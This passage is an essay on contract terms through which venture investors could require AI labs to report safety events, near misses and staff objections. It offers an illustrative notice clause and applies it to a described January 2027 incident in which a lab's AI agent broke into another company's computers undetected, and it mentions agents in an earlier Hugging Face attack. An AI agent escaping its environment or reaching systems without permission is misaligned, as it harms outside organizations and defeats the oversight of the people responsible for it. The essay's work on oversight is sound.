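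The third covenant, new in October 2025, requires the board to adopt a list of policies within 60 to 180 days. The seven example policies cover cash management, conduct, harassment, diversity and responsible governance, executive hiring, corruption and cybersecurity. None covers AI safety, but according to a footnote, the parties should adapt the list to the company's business. NVCA's wider set of model policies includes whistleblower programs, according to Foley, and an investor could ask to add one.

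Adding the lab's safety framework to the list would also be useful because the board must approve any material waiver of a listed policy. If officers wanted to release a model without a major test that the framework required, they would have to ask the directors first. The request would probably appear in the minutes, and a board observer might receive the papers.

### What triggers a notice

A safety covenant could copy the anti-corruption one and require notice when an authority opens an investigation. Labs would find that easy to accept, because they would know when an investigation had started and the news might become public anyway. But the notice would come too late to help much, and the covenant would not require notice of an escape that no authority investigated.

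A clause is better if it names the events that require notice, such as a model crossing a danger threshold or an agent reaching an outside computer. The contract should refer to the thresholds in the lab's framework as of the signing date, because the lab could otherwise avoid giving notice by rewriting the framework. But an old threshold may make little sense for a new kind of model, so the parties would need to update the thresholds at each funding round.

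The parties also have to decide how serious an event must be before the lab has to report it. A financial threshold, such as $10 million in losses, works for accounting but excludes near misses. The lab's own severity scale is more relevant, but staff who know that a "level 3" incident goes to investors may start calling it a level 2. A factual test, such as whether the agent reached another organization's computers, makes this harder. The lab can report smaller events as a periodic count, so investors can see a pattern without receiving a notice for every blocked attempt.

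The anti-corruption covenant requires notice "promptly", which gives the lab time to check its facts but also lets it argue about what counts as prompt. A fixed deadline is easier to enforce. It should run from when a named person learns of the event, because a lab can't report what it hasn't noticed. Early accounts are often wrong, as they were about the agents' motives in the Hugging Face attack, so the first notice should be short, with a fuller summary to follow.

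### Who reads the records

Most investors would learn more from a summary than from raw records, because few funds have the staff or computing power to analyze transcripts as METR's team did after the Hugging Face attack. The inspection clause doesn't require the lab to write a summary, so the contract has to require one separately. It also has to let someone compare the summary with the records, since the lab may leave out the worst parts.

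Sending everything to all Major Investors treats them equally and prevents any single fund from keeping a warning to itself, but it also creates the greatest risk of a leak. Some funds back several labs, and a partner who reads about one lab's failed safeguard will still know about it at a rival's board meeting. The lab would struggle to prove that the fund had broken confidentiality. A footnote in NVCA's form suggests adding a ban on disclosure to competitors. The contract could also require each fund to name a recipient who has no role at a rival lab.

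Sending the records to one representative, perhaps a partner at the lead investor, reduces that risk. But the other investors then depend on someone whose fund may care more about closing a funding round smoothly than about raising difficult safety questions.

An independent expert can read and understand sensitive records without passing them on. The lab may prefer this too, because one expert on its premises is easier to supervise than 20 funds. Hiring the expert costs little compared with investments of this size. The main risk is that the lab will reject every candidate who might criticize it, so the parties should name the expert in the contract.

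Using an expert also makes it easier to protect legal privilege. If the lab sends its lawyers' analysis to investors, it may lose the privilege, and someone suing the lab could then demand the analysis. NVCA's form offers a partial model. It requires a company that is considering selling itself to sign a common-interest agreement if the investors' lawyer asks for one. Such agreements are meant to let parties share privileged material without losing protection, but courts do not always uphold them, especially when the shared interest is commercial rather than legal. Giving investors and the expert the facts without the legal advice is safer. The summary would not normally be privileged, so the lab would write it knowing that a plaintiff might read it.

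The same approach helps with foreign investors, who may have agreed not to receive certain technical information. They could read that an agent had escaped and that the lab had fixed the flaw, but only the expert would read how the escape worked. The expert should be legally allowed to see that material.

Some investors won't want to see safety evidence. An investor that has read about a serious undisclosed incident may be unable to sell its shares without risking a fraud claim from the buyer. If someone is later hurt, the investor may also have to explain why it did nothing. Owning stock does not normally make an investor liable for the company's actions, but a lawsuit can be expensive even if it fails. The clause should therefore let each investor choose whether to receive notices. It should also let those who receive them warn the authorities about an immediate danger.

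### Reporting staff objections

Staff objections need the most care, because researchers may stop writing them down if investors can read them. Managers might also punish someone whose memo delayed a $10 billion funding round.

The lab could instead report how many employees objected in writing and whether managers accepted the objections, rejected them or left them open. Investors could then see whether disagreement is rising, and the lab wouldn't have to quote anyone. Adding the subject of each objection would tell investors more, but "one objection to the biology tests" could identify the author if only three people ran those tests.

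The number of objections alone can also mislead investors. A lab with 40 objections may have staff who feel free to speak up, while a lab with none may have frightened its staff into silence. The expert could read the objections with names removed and check whether the lab had counted them honestly. Some staff would still be recognizable from their subject or style, so the expert should not quote the objections to investors.

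### An illustrative clause

The following clause combines these choices. It is an invented example, and lawyers would need to adapt it to the rest of the contract.

> (1) Within five business days after an officer or the head of safety learns of a Safety Event, the Company shall tell each Recipient in writing what kind of event it was, when it happened and whether it is over. (2) Within 30 days after that notice, the Company shall send each Recipient a factual summary of any relevant test results, when staff and the board learned of the event, and what the Company has changed. (3) By January 30 and July 30 each year, the Company shall report to each Recipient the number of Near Misses and written staff objections to a model's testing or release in the previous half-year, and how many objections it accepted, rejected or left open. An officer shall certify the report. (4) The independent expert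 named in this agreement may read the records behind these documents on the Company's premises. The expert may tell Recipients only whether a document is accurate and complete and, in general terms, what is wrong with it. (5) The Company may withhold legal advice, employees' names, and technical details that could help someone misuse a model or that the reader may not lawfully receive. Confidentiality is not grounds for withholding other information this clause requires. (6) A Recipient or the expert may report an immediate threat to life to a public authority. (7) "Safety Event" means that a model has crossed a danger threshold in the Company's safety framework as of the date of this agreement, that an AI system has reached the internet or another organization's computers without permission, or that the law requires the Company to report an AI safety incident. "Near Miss" means an attempt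 to gain such access that staff or a safeguard stopped. "Recipient" means [named investor] and any other Major Investor that is not a Competitor and has asked for these notices. Each Recipient shall act through a person who has no role at a rival lab.

The clause names one investor so that the others can't vote to remove that investor's rights without its consent. If the parties put the clause among the form's other covenants, it will end when the company goes public unless they specify otherwise.

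### The clause applied to the January break-in

Suppose that the lab whose agent broke into another company's computers on January 5, 2027, had signed this clause, and that the researcher's memo about the insecure test environment was dated December 3.

| Date | What happens | What Recipients learn |
|---|---|---|
| January 7 | Staff find the agent and tell the head of safety | Nothing yet; the lab has until January 14 to give notice |
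| January 12 | The lab sends its notice | An agent entered another company's computers on January 5, and the event is over |
| January 26 | The lab asks stockholders to approve $10 billion of new stock | Whatever the lab discloses with the request |
| January 29 | The lab sends its half-year report | Staff made three written objections, and one is still open |
| February 11 | The summary is due | Nobody noticed the agent for two days, and the lab has since changed its test environment |
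| March 1 | The expert finishes reading the records | The summary is incomplete because it omits an earlier internal warning |

An investor who received monthly accounts under the standard form might have seen some higher legal costs on March 2. With this clause, it would have learned on January 12 about the break-in, two weeks before the lab asked it to consent to new stock. An investor with enough votes to block the round could have refused to decide until it had read the summary.

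The clause has weaknesses even in this favorable example. If staff had not told an officer or the head of safety, the five-day period would never have started. The January 29 report would not show that the open objection concerned the environment that failed, so an investor would learn of the connection only through the expert. The clause also does not let investors stop the lab from using the environment again. They could only ask questions, refuse to approve new stock or decline to invest more.

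### Whether investors ask for such terms

Venture investors have shown interest in responsible AI mostly through voluntary commitments and guides. Axios' *VC firms working with D.C. to "self-regulate" AI startup investing* (2023) reported that dozens of firms, including General Catalyst and Bain Capital Ventures, were said to have signed voluntary commitments. These asked firms and the companies they backed to test products for safety, and Lowenstein Sandler describes an accompanying protocol with step-by-step instructions. A voluntary promise to test does not give an investor the right to see the results.

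The best recent evidence is a survey of 56 venture investors that Reframe Venture, a responsible-investment network, ran with two partners between September 2025 and February 2026. *Pioneering VC Survey* (Fehlinger, 2026) reported that 73% thought companies with stronger responsible data and AI practices were more likely to succeed financially. But only 14% rated their own firm's ability to assess AI risk as good, and 27% thought they had enough expertise, according to ImpactAlpha's *VCs agree responsible AI is good business*. Fewer than half included responsible AI in their pre-investment research (UK Private Capital, 2026).

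These figures probably overstate interest across the industry, because the organizers distributed the survey through networks for responsible and impact investors. Even there, they got far fewer than the 100 responses they had hoped for.

The same groups released a guide for venture funds in late 2025. According to Project Liberty Institute's *Venture Capital Tools for Responsible and Impactful Investment in AI* (2025), the guide's questions help investors find a company's blind spots, hidden technical or governance problems, and dependence on suppliers. Reframe Venture's *Almost-Year-End-Wrap-Up* (2025) describes the guide as a way to work out which questions matter, rather than a form to send to founders. The guide could help an investor prepare to meet with a lab, but the investor would still have to write its own contract terms.

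Radical Ventures scores each AI risk by how likely it is and how much harm it could do, then suggests ways to reduce it. Paladin Capital Group's *Investment Principles and Commitments on Trust, Safety, and Security* commits the fund to ensuring that the companies it backs fix security flaws quickly and encourage people to report them. Those reports go to the companies, not the fund.

More pressure may come from limited partners, the pension funds and other institutions that invest in venture funds. *Investors Backing Venture Capital Are Concerned by the Social Impact of AI* (Fehlinger, 2025) describes a study in which 75% of those surveyed considered harm from data and AI a significant long-term investment risk. Reframe Venture says some large limited partners already require reporting on AI. A fund that has to report on AI has a practical reason to seek better information from the companies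 it backs.

None of these surveys and guides describes an investor asking a lab for a contractual right to see test results, incident logs or staff objections. Such rights could exist in private side letters, but no public evidence suggests that they are common.

Competition for shares could explain why. Investors have competed to buy into both OpenAI and Anthropic, and a fund that insists on a safety clause could lose its place in the round to one that doesn't. But this is an inference from the labs' bargaining power, because no investor has publicly described losing an allocation over such a request. Lack of expertise is equally plausible, since a fund that can't interpret a test result has little reason to use its leverage asking for one.

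An independent expert would help with the second problem but not with the first, competition among investors. To overcome that, several of the largest investors in a round would probably have to ask for the same clause, because a lab can replace one fund much more easily than it can replace half of a $20 billion round.
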